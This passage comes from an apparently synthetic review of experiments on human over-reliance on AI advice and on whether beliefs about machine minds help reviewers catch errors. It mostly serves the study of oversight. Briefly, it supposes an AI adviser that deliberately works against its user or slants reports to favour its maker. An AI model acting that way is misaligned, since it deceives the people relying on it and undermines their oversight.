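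Time pressure had less effect on copying. In the second experiment, people with only 30 seconds per puzzle followed 72 per cent of the wrong answers, while people with no time limit followed 75 per cent.

Across the three experiments, Shaw and Nave compared people who followed a wrong answer with people who rejected it and solved the puzzle. The odds of following were 4.4 times as high for each additional standard deviation of trust in AI. They were about half as high for each standard deviation of enjoyment of demanding thought, and nearly two-thirds lower for each standard deviation in scores on a short intelligence test.

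The researchers measured trust after the puzzles, so the chatbot's answers may have affected that trust. They also did not ask whether participants thought the chatbot had a mind. A person can trust a chatbot because she thinks it understands the puzzle, or because she thinks it calculates like a machine.

Shaw and Nave doubt that people were merely saving effort. They argue that a fluent, confident answer seems authoritative and stops people from noticing that they should think again. If so, making checks easier won't always be enough, because a reviewer has to doubt the answer before she considers whether a check is worth the effort.

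### Fewer people say "I don't know"

An overseer sometimes has to admit that she can't tell whether an output is right. In the pump office, "I can't verify this rating" may be a reviewer's most useful comment of the week. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to AI makes people less willing to admit that they don't know.

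In five experiments, researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could decline to answer any question. The researchers chose details unlikely to appear in online text, and an AI model that nearly always got them wrong. In the first four experiments, participants with access to AI advice could ask for it, and in the last it appeared automatically. Some participants in the last three experiments gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

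| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | | |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | | |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

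Access to AI nearly ended people's willingness to say "I don't know", and paying them restored only a little of it. In the third experiment, where participants were reminded of the payment rule with every question, paid participants with AI declined to answer 8 per cent of questions, compared with 41 per cent for those without AI. Under that rule, the average participant with AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for one without AI.

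In the same experiment, payment did make people somewhat more independent. They asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, down from 5.3, and gave more right answers.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people weren't sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants had no way of knowing this in advance, and someone who has just received an answer has more reason to offer one than someone with nothing to go on. The drop in right answers among people with AI is more worrying, because some of them must have abandoned right answers they would have given without it. In the second experiment, unpaid participants were also much more confident with AI (averaging 76 out of 100, against 30 without it), although they were right far less often.

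None of the five experiments gave people the same wrong answers from a human, so they can't test the third view's prediction that people would respond in much the same way to a human who seemed as knowledgeable as the machine. A confident film buff might have stopped them saying "I don't know" just as effectively.

### How beliefs about minds could still matter

People who think that beliefs about minds are important can accept nearly all of this evidence. Someone may expect a computer to give bad dating advice because she thinks giving good advice requires having been in love. Whether she takes the advice then depends on how capable she thinks the computer is, which in turn depends on her belief about minds. An analysis that held perceived capability constant would miss the effect of that belief, just as a study of car accidents that compared only equally wet roads would miss the effect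 of rain.

The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* allows a partial test. Thirteen people rated how much each of 93 kinds of decision involved emotions. The table gives the average preference for AI (d), with the number of results in brackets.

| | Less emotional tasks | More emotional tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.07 (83 results) | 0.18 (50 results) |
| AI seems less capable | −0.53 (87 results) | −0.50 (194 results) |

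At each level of capability, it made little difference how emotional the task was, which supports the third view. But AI seemed less capable in 80 per cent of the results for more emotional tasks (194 of 244), compared with 51 per cent for less emotional ones (87 of 170), which supports the objection. The difference could be because people think that emotional tasks require feelings and that machines have none. It could also be because the AI of those years really was worse at emotional tasks, or because researchers mostly chose emotional tasks that it did badly.

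The need for personal treatment may also partly reflect beliefs about what machines are. One of the studies in the meta-analysis, by Longoni and colleagues, found that people thought a computerised doctor less able than a human one to recognise what was unique about their condition. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants thought people were better than the model at treating each student individually, but did not think this of American states.

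Those participants also rated humans as better at learning from mistakes, averaging between 3.7 and 3.9 on a scale from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (the human is much better). This could explain why seeing one error puts people off an algorithm so much, since a person who errs may do better next time while a fixed formula will repeat its mistake. The belief that machines learn less from mistakes is about what kind of thing a machine is, but not necessarily about whether it has a mind. Dietvorst and colleagues collected these ratings as exploratory data and did not test whether they explained people's choices.

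Some evidence suggests that capability doesn't fully explain how people respond to AI, even if perceptions of mind can shape how capable it seems. Bigman and Gray's participants objected to a computer choosing risky surgery for a child even when the child recovered. In de Visser and colleagues' experiments, trust in human-like agents fell less as their advice got worse. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, combined 287 results from more than 119,000 people and found that both anthropomorphism and capability influenced acceptance of AI, though accepting a system is different from checking its work.

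Experiments by Dietvorst, Bogert, Shaw, Marcoccia and their colleagues show that people's reliance can change considerably in response to errors, difficulty and payment, none of which gives anyone much reason to change their mind about machine consciousness. But the experiments did not measure beliefs about machine minds, so they cannot show that such beliefs don't matter. A direct test would ask people in advance whether a system has a mind and how often they expect it to be wrong, then check whether people who agree about its accuracy but disagree about its mind catch different numbers of errors. The answer may depend on the job, since most members of the public surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues thought that an AI judge would need subjective experience, and presumably few would say the same of an AI that reads certificates.

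## Whether it is intelligence, feeling or intention that people deny

A reviewer who says that a language model has no real mind may mean that it can't reason, that it feels nothing, or that it wants nothing. People may oversee a model more carefully if they think it can't reason, and less carefully if they think it has no intentions. Whether they think it has feelings may hardly matter. Researchers who ask only about "mind" would mix these effects together.

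### Forty questions about population

*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) measured what people thought of a model's mind and how often they followed its advice. The researchers asked 410 American adults 40 questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population. After each answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had answered the same questions earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy.

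Participants also rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on conscious experience and on 20 other mental states. Ten of these concerned intelligence, such as memory, planning and reasoning, and ten concerned experience, such as fear, guilt and pleasure. About half the participants gave these ratings before answering the population questions, and the rest did so afterwards.

On average, participants rated ChatGPT's intelligence at 59 and its capacity for experience at 12, and 43 per cent gave its consciousness the lowest possible rating. The advice contradicted participants' first answers on 39 per cent of the questions, and they reversed their answer on 58 per cent of those.

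People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT took more of its advice (B = 0.31), and people who attributed more experience to it took less (B = −1.04, p = 0.042). Each B is the change in the percentage of contradictory advice that people accepted for one extra point on the rating scale. The second number looks much larger, but the two are hard to compare, because the researchers' equation lets the effect of each attribution depend on the other:

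change in acceptance = 0.31 × intelligence − 1.04 × experience + 0.01 × intelligence × experience

The −1.04 therefore appears to apply to someone who attributes no intelligence to ChatGPT. For someone who rates its intelligence at the average of 59, each extra point of experience they attribute to it goes with a fall of only about 0.45 percentage points (−1.04 + 0.01 × 59).

According to this equation, someone who thinks ChatGPT is very intelligent but feels nothing should accept the most advice. If two people both attribute no experience to ChatGPT, but one rates its intelligence at 84 and the other at 34 (about one standard deviation above and below the average), the equation predicts that the first will accept about 16 percentage points more of the contradictory advice. If the first person instead rated its capacity for experience at 20, her predicted acceptance would fall by about 4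 points.

These predictions are rough because the interaction term was not statistically significant in this analysis and the paper rounds it to 0.01. The rounding alone is enough to erase the 4-point fall. The evidence that denying feeling raises acceptance is therefore weakest for people who think ChatGPT is very intelligent. There is stronger evidence for the link between perceived intelligence and acceptance.

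The two people in this example would give much the same answer to a survey question about whether ChatGPT has feelings. But one thinks it is a brilliant machine and the other thinks it is a poor one, so the equation predicts that they will treat its advice quite differently. A questionnaire that covers only consciousness or feeling would count both as disbelievers.

### Saying "I trust it" and taking its advice

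Colombatto and colleagues found strong evidence that people who think a chatbot is more conscious do not take more of its advice on population questions, although critics of human-like AI often worry that such people will believe whatever it tells them. The correlation was slightly negative (r = −0.10), and in a Bayesian analysis the data were about 50 times more likely if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people's idea of consciousness combines intelligence, which goes with taking more advice, and feeling, which goes with taking less.

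Yet people who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT also said they trusted its advice more in general (r = 0.25). If the researchers had only asked about trust, they could have concluded that belief in machine consciousness makes people credulous. People who said they trusted ChatGPT on this task did take more of its advice (r = 0.58), but the part of trust that went with attributing consciousness did not show up in their behavior. Colombatto and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a machine's human-likeness also affected stated trust more than behavior.

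The participants' habits fit this pattern. People who often used companion apps such as Replika attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT but took less of its advice, while people who often used assistants such as Siri took more of it. How often people used chatbots such as ChatGPT was not significantly related to how much consciousness they attributed to ChatGPT or how much of its advice they took, although Colombatto and Fleming's earlier survey had found that frequent ChatGPT users attributed more consciousness to it.

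This study can't show that beliefs about intelligence cause people to take advice. Some people may like ChatGPT, and so both rate its intelligence highly and follow its advice. Participants rated its intelligence about the same whether they did so before or after seeing the advice, so the task itself is less likely to have shaped the ratings.

A more serious limit for the question of oversight is that taking the advice made little difference to accuracy. The advice was right 62.5 per cent of the time, and participants' own first answers 62.7 per cent. When two equally accurate sources disagree on a question with two possible answers, each is right about half the time, so switching to the advice was about as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Participants ended up with 63.1 per cent right. The main analyses also counted acceptance of right and wrong advice together, so they can't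 show whether people who thought ChatGPT intelligent were worse at spotting its errors. And participants could only compare the advice with what they already believed, whereas a reviewer in the pump office can open the certificate.

### When a machine talks about its feelings

Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people who attribute feelings to an AI may expect it to be volatile or biased, and so trust it less with facts. They may also trust it less because a machine with feelings makes them uneasy. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which people found a computer more unnerving when it was described as able to feel hunger and fear than when it was described only as able to plan and act. The explanation offered was that people consider feeling essential to humans and fundamentally absent from machines. If so, essentialist disbelief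 could itself make people recoil from a machine that seems to feel.

In their own experiment, Jang and colleagues had 193 university students complete a short scripted session with an AI counsellor. The counsellor looked either machine-like or human-like, and it disclosed either no feelings of its own, a little about its experiences, or deep emotions. Students felt closest to the machine-like counsellor when it disclosed a little and less close when it disclosed deep emotions, and their trust showed a similar pattern. Ratings of the human-like counsellor generally rose as it disclosed more. Talk of feelings can therefore raise or lower trust, depending on how human the machine looks. However, the students gave their ratings after only one conversation and had no advice to check.

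The task matters as well. Hüholt (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, reports three experiments with 624 people in total. Participants wanted more signs of warmth and empathy from a chatbot for tasks they associated with humans than for tasks they associated with computers, but the amount of agency they wanted changed much less. Human-like tasks also led people to see more of a mind in ChatGPT but to trust it less, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that seeing a mind always increases trust. Few people would want empathy from a program that reads pressure ratings, so a reviewer's views about machine feelings probably matter less in the pump office than in a counselling service.

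### An AI that seems to understand you

People can also believe that a chatbot understands them without believing that it feels anything. Mizrak, Ozer Kirgiz and Demirel (2026), in *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, tested whether an AI that seems to understand its user gains influence over factual questions too. They use "halo" to mean a possible reasoning error, in which someone who feels understood by an AI infers that it also knows the facts.

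They asked 462 working adults six questions about which of two countries had the larger population. After each answer, an AI recommended the other country. Half the participants received a neutral message that recorded their choice and gave the recommendation. The others received a message that acknowledged their point of view, said their answer was understandable, and then gave the same recommendation in a warmer and more personal way. Those who received the warmer messages rated the AI's social intelligence at 3.46 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.89 in the neutral group.

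The AI always disagreed with the participant, so it was right exactly when the participant had been wrong. The table gives the percentage of answers that participants changed.

| | Neutral message | Understanding message |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a right answer to a wrong one | 24.2% | 32.3% |
| Changed a wrong answer to a right one | 26.3% | 39.4% |

The warmer message therefore increased harmful reliance by about eight percentage points and helpful reliance by about 13. The two effects did not differ significantly (p = 0.289).

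The same percentages give a rough sensitivity (d′) of 0.07 with the neutral message and 0.19 with the warmer one, so neither group could tell good recommendations from bad ones to any useful degree. The criterion (c) went from −0.67 to −0.36, which means people rejected recommendations less readily, good or bad, and this seems to be the warmer message's main effect.

The warmer message made little difference to how many questions people got right. Participants' first answers were right 64 per cent of the time. If that was true of both groups, about 58 per cent of the final answers were right in each. The message helped people whose first answer was wrong more than it hurt people whose first answer was right, but more people started with the right answer, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The same message could improve a reviewer's decisions in an office where the model is usually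 right when the two disagree, and it would do the most damage where the reviewer is usually right.

Mizrak and colleagues can't say which part of the message mattered. It was longer than the neutral one and reassured people about their first answer, so participants may have been responding to flattery or detail. People who rated the AI as more socially intelligent also tended to rate it as more reliable and more worth deferring to, but they gave all these ratings after the six questions. The analysis that tested whether the message affected harmful reliance through perceived social intelligence was inconclusive (p = 0.092).

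If the halo explanation is right, denying that a machine has feelings would do little to protect a reviewer from being swayed by it. She could be certain that the model feels nothing and still be swayed when it writes that it can see why she read the rating as 16 bar. To resist, she would have to remember that the model can recognise how she reached her answer without having the right one.

### Fear of betrayal

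Intention raises a different problem, because an adviser with intentions could choose to work against the person who relies on it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Trust, and Perceptions of Agency*, Vanneste and Puranam argue that seeing more agency in an AI can either raise or lower trust in it. Their working-paper version defines agency as the capacity to think, plan and act, so someone who sees agency in an AI credits it with both intelligence and the ability to decide what to do.

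They describe three effects. People who see more agency in an AI will think it more capable and so trust it more. They will also judge the AI more on its own apparent character and less on its designer's. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* compares the AI to a puppet whose strings become less noticeable as it becomes more animated. Finally, people will expect to feel worse if the AI lets them down. Economists call this betrayal aversion, a dislike of having one's trust violated that goes beyond any loss of money.

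If this is right, a reviewer who denies that the model has any agency should fear betrayal less but ask more questions about the company that made it. Asking those questions would be useful to an overseer, but people may not do it. When a robot offered participants in Lebrun and colleagues' study a suspiciously cheap car, they were less suspicious of the human manager too.

Vanneste and Puranam's argument is theoretical, and the closest experiments compare machines with people. In one of them, *A Jagged Little Pill* (Kormylo, 2023), 275 people played an investment game for real money. In each round, they could invest by themselves or let an adviser decide. The adviser was a business student on a video call for some participants and an algorithm for others. Both advisers used the same formula, which in a simulation had earned 65 per cent more than volunteers earned on their own.

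After ten rounds, some participants read that the adviser would occasionally over-invest on purpose, even when it was not confident in the market. Others read that the adviser would occasionally make an accidental error, and the rest received no warning. Neither risk lowered the average return participants could expect. The table shows how often people used the adviser in the next 30 rounds.

| | No warning | Warning of accidental error | Warning of betrayal |
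|---|---|---|---|
| Human adviser | 45.1% | 45.2% | 29.1% |
| Algorithm | 40.6% | 48.9% | 46.2% |

The warning of betrayal reduced people's use of the human adviser but not of the algorithm. A warning of accidental errors did not reduce their use of the human adviser, so people seem to have objected to the intention and not just to the risk. A smaller experiment with 123 students found a similar pattern, although the fall in use of the human adviser was less certain (12 percentage points, p = 0.091). The study later appeared in a journal as *Till Tech Do Us Part*.

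In this game, people who avoided the human adviser earned about $2 less on average, from a typical total of about $10. The algorithm's users were right to stay calm, because the warning did not affect their expected return. Staying calm would be more dangerous in a pump office where the model came from a pump manufacturer. A reviewer who thinks only people can betray her might read a warning about the manufacturer's interests and carry on as before.

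Kormylo's participants also met the human adviser face to face, and that social contact may have made the idea of betrayal feel worse. But people seem to treat possible betrayal by a human differently in other settings too. In *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?*, Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo used a trust game, in which one player decides whether to rely on another who can take advantage of them. The second player was either a human or a machine that made each choice with the same probability as humans did. Participants trusted the human less, even after the researchers accounted for participants' expectations and attitudes to uncertainty.

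Both experiments suggest that people fear betrayal by humans more than by machines. Vanneste and Puranam's theory depends on people fearing betrayal more from an AI that seems to plan and choose than from one that seems to follow fixed rules, and neither experiment shows this. Lebrun and colleagues made a similar comparison, and their participants were not significantly more suspicious of the more independent robot's offers.

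### From clever to good

People who believe a machine is intelligent may also assume it has good intentions. Many AI safety researchers think this is a mistake. According to the orthogonality thesis, an agent of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, so people cannot infer a machine's intentions from its intelligence. Some philosophers disagree, arguing that a sufficiently rational agent would discover moral truths and want to act on them.

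In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett found across nine studies, with 3,895 participants in total, that ordinary people expected more intelligent AIs to be more moral. In one study, 362 people in Britain read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom, whose intelligence was very low until a scientific breakthrough increased it dramatically. The researchers told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they might be.

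On seven-point scales, participants' ratings of how well OmegaAI understood morality rose by about 2.5 points after the breakthrough. This is fairly reasonable, because a more capable system should be better at predicting what people will condemn. But participants also rated OmegaAI about 1.8 points higher on motivation to help others, avoid harm and be fair, compared with a rise of 0.8 for Tom. Trust in OmegaAI rose by about 2 points, while trust in Tom barely changed.

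These participants may have been roughly right about today's systems. Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable models tend to agree more closely with human moral judgments, but they attribute this largely to developers' safety training. Someone who attributes it to intelligence would wrongly expect the same agreement from a highly capable model that had not had that training.

Across the nine studies, describing an AI as more intelligent sometimes raised its perceived danger, sometimes lowered it and sometimes made no difference. In one study, the 187 people who read about OmegaAI expected the breakthrough to make it both more trustworthy and more dangerous. People may think a clever machine probably means well and still worry about how much harm it could do. All these judgments were about imaginary AIs, and nobody had to decide whether to accept an AI's work.

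A reviewer could therefore overlook a slanted report for opposite reasons. She may think that the model wants nothing and so can't favour a supplier, which would fit Garvey and colleagues' finding that people react more calmly to bad offers from an AI. Or she may think that a system so intelligent must be fair. Doubting the model's intelligence would remove only the second reason.

The table below lists what each kind of denial predicts. "Experimental" means that researchers varied the factor, "correlational" that they only measured it, and "conjectural" that the prediction still needs a direct test. The outcomes are mostly trust and acceptance, because these studies did not observe how carefully people checked an AI's work.

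| What the overseer denies | Predicted behaviour | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Takes less of the AI's advice | Correlational (Colombatto and colleagues) |
| Intelligence | Expects less goodwill from the AI and says she trusts it less | Experimental, with imaginary AIs (Myers and Everett) |
| Feeling, while granting intelligence | Takes more advice on factual questions | Correlational (Colombatto and colleagues) |
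| Consciousness | Says she trusts AI less, but takes about as much advice | Correlational (Colombatto and colleagues) |
| That the AI understands her | Follows less of its advice, whether right or wrong | Experimental for the wording of messages, conjectural for the belief (Mizrak and colleagues) |
| That the adviser could betray her | Keeps using it after a warning about its intentions | Experimental for algorithms against humans, conjectural for the belief (Kormylo) |
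| Agency | Fears betrayal less and judges the AI more by its maker | Conjectural (Vanneste and Puranam) |
| Any motive | Looks less hard for favouritism | Conjectural |

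## Whether disbelief helps people detect errors or only makes them refuse more

People who deny that machines have minds may reject more of a model's work without checking it any better. If disbelief only makes them quicker to reject work (a lower criterion), a company could get the same result by telling reviewers to reject anything they are unsure about. Disbelief would be more valuable if it made people better at telling correct work from incorrect work (a higher sensitivity).

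To distinguish better error detection from more frequent refusal, researchers have to vary whether the machine is right and record what people accept. Several experiments have done this while also changing how they described the machine or its advice, but none changed only what people believed about its mind.

### Machines, tools and companions

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to change how people think about language models and then watched them use one. In the first of two studies, 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of computing watched either no video or one of three videos of up to five minutes. The videos had the same narrator, introduction and account of how models learn from data. One presented models as machines and explained how they predict the next word. Another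 presented them as tools and gave tips on using them. The third presented them as companions, and the narrator said in the third video that talking to a model is "like talking to a close friend who truly cares about you".

Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired. People who saw the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. They gave higher ratings for both cognitive capacities (5.00 vs. 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 vs. 1.62). The machine and tool videos did not noticeably change these ratings.

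The second study took place nine months later, with 604 people who used language models no more than about twice a week. They watched the same videos or none, then each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were right and half were wrong, and half of each kind contradicted themselves. For example, one answer said people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that the Jamaican government has banned diving there completely, and then that several tour companies offer it. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers measured reliance by how often participants chose Theta's.

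The videos made no significant difference by that measure. People chose Theta's answer 75 per cent of the time after the machine video, 74 after the tool video, 77 after the companion video and 76 after no video. But people who watched the machine video reacted more strongly when an answer contradicted itself (p = 0.004).

In the table, a contradiction is the error to detect, and choosing the other answer counts as rejecting Theta's. Chen and colleagues did not calculate sensitivity (d′) or criterion (c), so the values here are rough estimates from their reported averages.

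| | Agreed with consistent answers | Agreed with contradictory answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine video | 87.3% | 57.1% | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| All participants | 85.2% | 62.3% | 0.73 | 0.68 |

The second row includes the machine group, so it understates the difference. If the four groups count equally, the other three had a combined d′ of about 0.65.

Chen and colleagues suggest that describing models as machines may make people more sceptical. But general scepticism would have made the machine group reject more consistent answers as well as more contradictory ones, and they agreed with consistent answers at least as often as everyone else. The groups' criteria, or overall tendencies to reject answers, were nearly equal, which suggests that the video made people better at noticing contradictions without making them more inclined to refuse. Defenders of disbelief hope for this kind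 of improvement, but the result comes from one experiment and needs replication.

### Why disbelief may not explain the result

The machine video doesn't include the claim that language models have no minds, and in the first study it did not lower people's ratings of the models' mental capacities. It also left viewers more positive about language models than people who saw no video (4.98 against 4.48 out of 7). So the people who were best at noticing contradictions had probably not become more convinced that the models have no minds, or more negative about the technology.

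They had learned from the video that a model assigns probabilities to possible next words, picks one of the likelier ones, and can give different responses to the same question. Someone who knows this has less reason to assume that the end of a model's paragraph will agree with its beginning. This may explain why the video worked, but Chen and colleagues did not test which part of it mattered.

The companion video is a closer test of whether beliefs about minds matter, because it did change them. Its viewers saw more mind in language models in both studies, but they did not rely on Theta significantly more than other people. This counts against the fear that seeing a mind in a machine makes people accept its output uncritically. However, the change in belief was small, and the video may have had opposing effects, since its viewers in the first study trusted models' output less than viewers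 of the tool video did (4.31 against 4.77).

Chen and colleagues also found that for each extra point participants gave language models on cognitive capacities, their odds of agreeing with Theta were about 18 per cent higher. Ratings of emotional capacities did not significantly predict agreement. The cognitive result fits Colombatto and colleagues' finding that people who think ChatGPT is intelligent take more of its advice. But the analysis counted agreement with right and wrong answers together, so it shows only that people who doubted the models' intelligence rejected more of Theta's answers.

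### Noticing contradictions, missing errors

Being good at noticing contradictions did not help people find wrong answers. Participants agreed with Theta 79.7 per cent of the time when it was wrong and 70.7 per cent of the time when it was right. Treating wrong answers as the errors to detect gives a d′ of about −0.29, so people were, if anything, more likely to reject a right answer than a wrong one. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.056), but there is no sign that participants could tell right answers from wrong ones.

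The questions partly explain this. The researchers chose facts that few people know, and several of the right answers are surprising. One question was whether gorillas have twice as many hairs per square inch as humans. They don't, but a model's wrong answer would match what many people already think. Participants were also more confident when Theta was wrong, and spent less time on the question (63 seconds versus 71).

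Participants spent longer on a question when Theta's answer contradicted itself (77 seconds against 57) and were about twice as likely to want to ask a follow-up question (43 per cent against 22). This extra effort did not make them more accurate. They got 44.9 per cent of questions right when Theta's answers were contradictory and 45.1 per cent when they were consistent, both slightly below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

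That was bound to happen to some extent, because contradictory answers were as likely to be right as consistent ones. Someone who rejected every contradictory answer would have rejected as many right answers as wrong ones. In real work, a report that contradicts itself is more likely to contain a mistake, so noticing contradictions should help more.

The machine group's advantage might still have little practical value. Suppose that 60 of every 100 wrong pump reports contradict themselves, but only 10 of every 100 right ones do. A reviewer who rejected reports at the machine group's rates would catch about 31 of 100 wrong reports and send back 16 of 100 right ones. At the rates for all participants, she would do slightly worse, catching 29 and sending back 17. In both cases, she would miss more than two-thirds of the errors. She could do far better by opening the test certificates. Chen and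 colleagues' participants had no such document to open, because Theta's answers came without sources.

 

### Slower, but no more accurate

People may also become more careful when they know that advice comes from a machine. Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, ran two experiments, each with 46 people who were not recruited for medical training. Participants looked at X-rays of limbs, each with the advice "Fractured" or "Not fractured", and pressed a key to agree or disagree. In the first experiment, the advice supposedly came from an AI for half of the task and from other participants for the other half. In the second, it supposedly came from an AI for half and from trained radiologists for the other half. The advice was right about 65 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 60 per cent in the second.

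People took longer to respond to the AI's advice, by 90 milliseconds in the first experiment and 47 in the second. To find out why, the researchers used a model in which evidence for agreeing and evidence for disagreeing both build up over time, and the person responds when one of them reaches a threshold. Slower responses could mean that evidence builds up more slowly or that people need more of it before they respond.

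The results favoured the second explanation. In the first experiment, participants needed 3.51 units of evidence to agree with correct advice from people and 3.90 to agree with correct advice from the AI. Evidence built up at about 4 units per second in both cases, so the extra 0.39 units would take about a tenth of a second, close to the delay the researchers observed. Thresholds for disagreeing also tended to be higher for the AI. The second experiment showed a similar but less certain pattern, though the threshold for disagreeing with correct advice was probably no higher for the AI.

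Moving the criterion for rejecting an output reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. A reviewer who waits for more evidence before deciding either way should make fewer of both, because a misleading first impression is less likely to determine the decision.

But the extra caution did not make people measurably more accurate. In the first experiment, the source of the advice, AI or human, made no detectable difference to how often participants agreed with it. In the second, participants agreed with correct advice about unbroken bones 88 per cent of the time when it came from the AI and 92 per cent when it came from radiologists, so they rejected slightly more good advice from the AI. The researchers reported no matching gain in catching the AI's mistakes.

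A tenth of a second may be too short to help, especially as the program kept prompting participants to hurry. People's general preference for agreeing was also 5 to 30 times larger than this effect. The researchers didn't ask why people were cautious. They suggest participants may have been less certain of the AI's accuracy, which would be doubt about its competence rather than disbelief in its mind.

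These participants were much better at spotting wrong advice than Chen and colleagues' participants. In the first experiment, they agreed with 82 per cent of right advice and 26 per cent of wrong advice, which gives a d′ of about 1.6. The researchers had picked the fractures that were easiest to see, so the evidence was visible on the screen. Whether people can see the evidence probably matters far more than who they think is advising them.

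### Refusing more without detecting more

In an experiment on computer security, labelling advice as coming from an AI affected people's decisions more than whether the advice was right. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* (van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which trained 57 master's students to judge how likely attackers were to exploit a software flaw. Each student read eight reports based on real ones from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre. Every report ended with a recommendation to rate the risk as medium or high, attributed either to a human analyst with over 15 years of experience or to "HackHunter", an algorithm with high accuracy scores. The researchers made some recommendations wrong by switching the centre's own rating.

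The odds that a student would disagree with a recommendation were about 1.9 times as high when it came from the algorithm, HackHunter. The odds were only about 1.4 times as high when the recommendation was wrong, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.071). The students showed little ability to tell which recommendations to overrule, though a manager might have mistaken their disagreement with HackHunter for vigilance. Students with more security experience disagreed less overall, and there was no sign that they were better at picking out the wrong recommendations.

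The students were beginners, and the study did not report whether the label changed their ability to detect errors. A much larger study, Altay and Gilardi's *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), addresses that more directly, though with news headlines instead of professional advice. It included two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, participants saw 16 headlines, half of them true, and rated either their accuracy or their own willingness to share them.

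Labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered these ratings by 2.7 percentage points, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. Labelling a headline as false lowered them by 9.3 points. Participants could partly tell true headlines from false ones, but the AI label didn't help them do so. It made them slightly more doubtful of both, as a change in criterion would.

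The second experiment tested what people thought the label meant. The label lowered ratings when participants got no explanation of it, or read that an AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, but not when they read that the AI had only polished the text or written a first draft. People's doubts therefore depended on how much the machine had done without a human, which they could consider without having a view on whether it had a mind.

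### What physicians say and what they do

People who say they think less of a machine's advice may still follow it. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis. Six of the diagnoses were right and two were wrong. Human experts had prepared all of them, but half the experimental conditions attributed them to "CHEST-AI" and the other half to Dr S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Physicians read that their adviser, whether AI or human, performed as well as experts in the field.

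Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they thought it came from the AI (p = 0.001). The rating combined how much they agreed with the findings, how useful they found them, how much they trusted the adviser and whether they would consult it again. The other physicians, who had less expertise in reading X-rays, did not rate the two advisers significantly differently.

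The label had no significant effect on which diagnoses either group accepted, so physicians who thought the advice came from an AI were not significantly better at rejecting its wrong diagnoses. Many accepted wrong diagnoses from either adviser. Among radiologists, 28 per cent accepted both wrong diagnoses and 28 per cent rejected both. Among the other physicians, 42 per cent accepted both and 17 per cent rejected both.

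Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or that the ratings didn't reflect what physicians thought. Effort may also have played a part, since giving a lower rating takes no work, while physicians who rejected a diagnosis had to supply another one. Physicians were less confident when they followed wrong advice, so some probably sensed a problem and accepted the diagnosis anyway.

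The experiment could have missed a modest benefit. If the radiologists were split evenly between the two advisers, each half judged only about 138 wrong diagnoses, too few to reliably detect a difference of ten percentage points. Still, the physicians' attitudes to AI did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice.

A later study of physicians also found that attitudes predicted behaviour poorly, though it was not a replication, because all the advice came from an AI. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The classification was worthless, because in both groups 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. The physicians saw the result after each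 decision.

Participants gave the drug to 89 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 per cent of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others, although the right answer was 50 for both. Neither their attitudes to AI nor how reliable they thought this AI was significantly affected whom they treated.

In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37 per cent of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, though the correct rating for both was zero.

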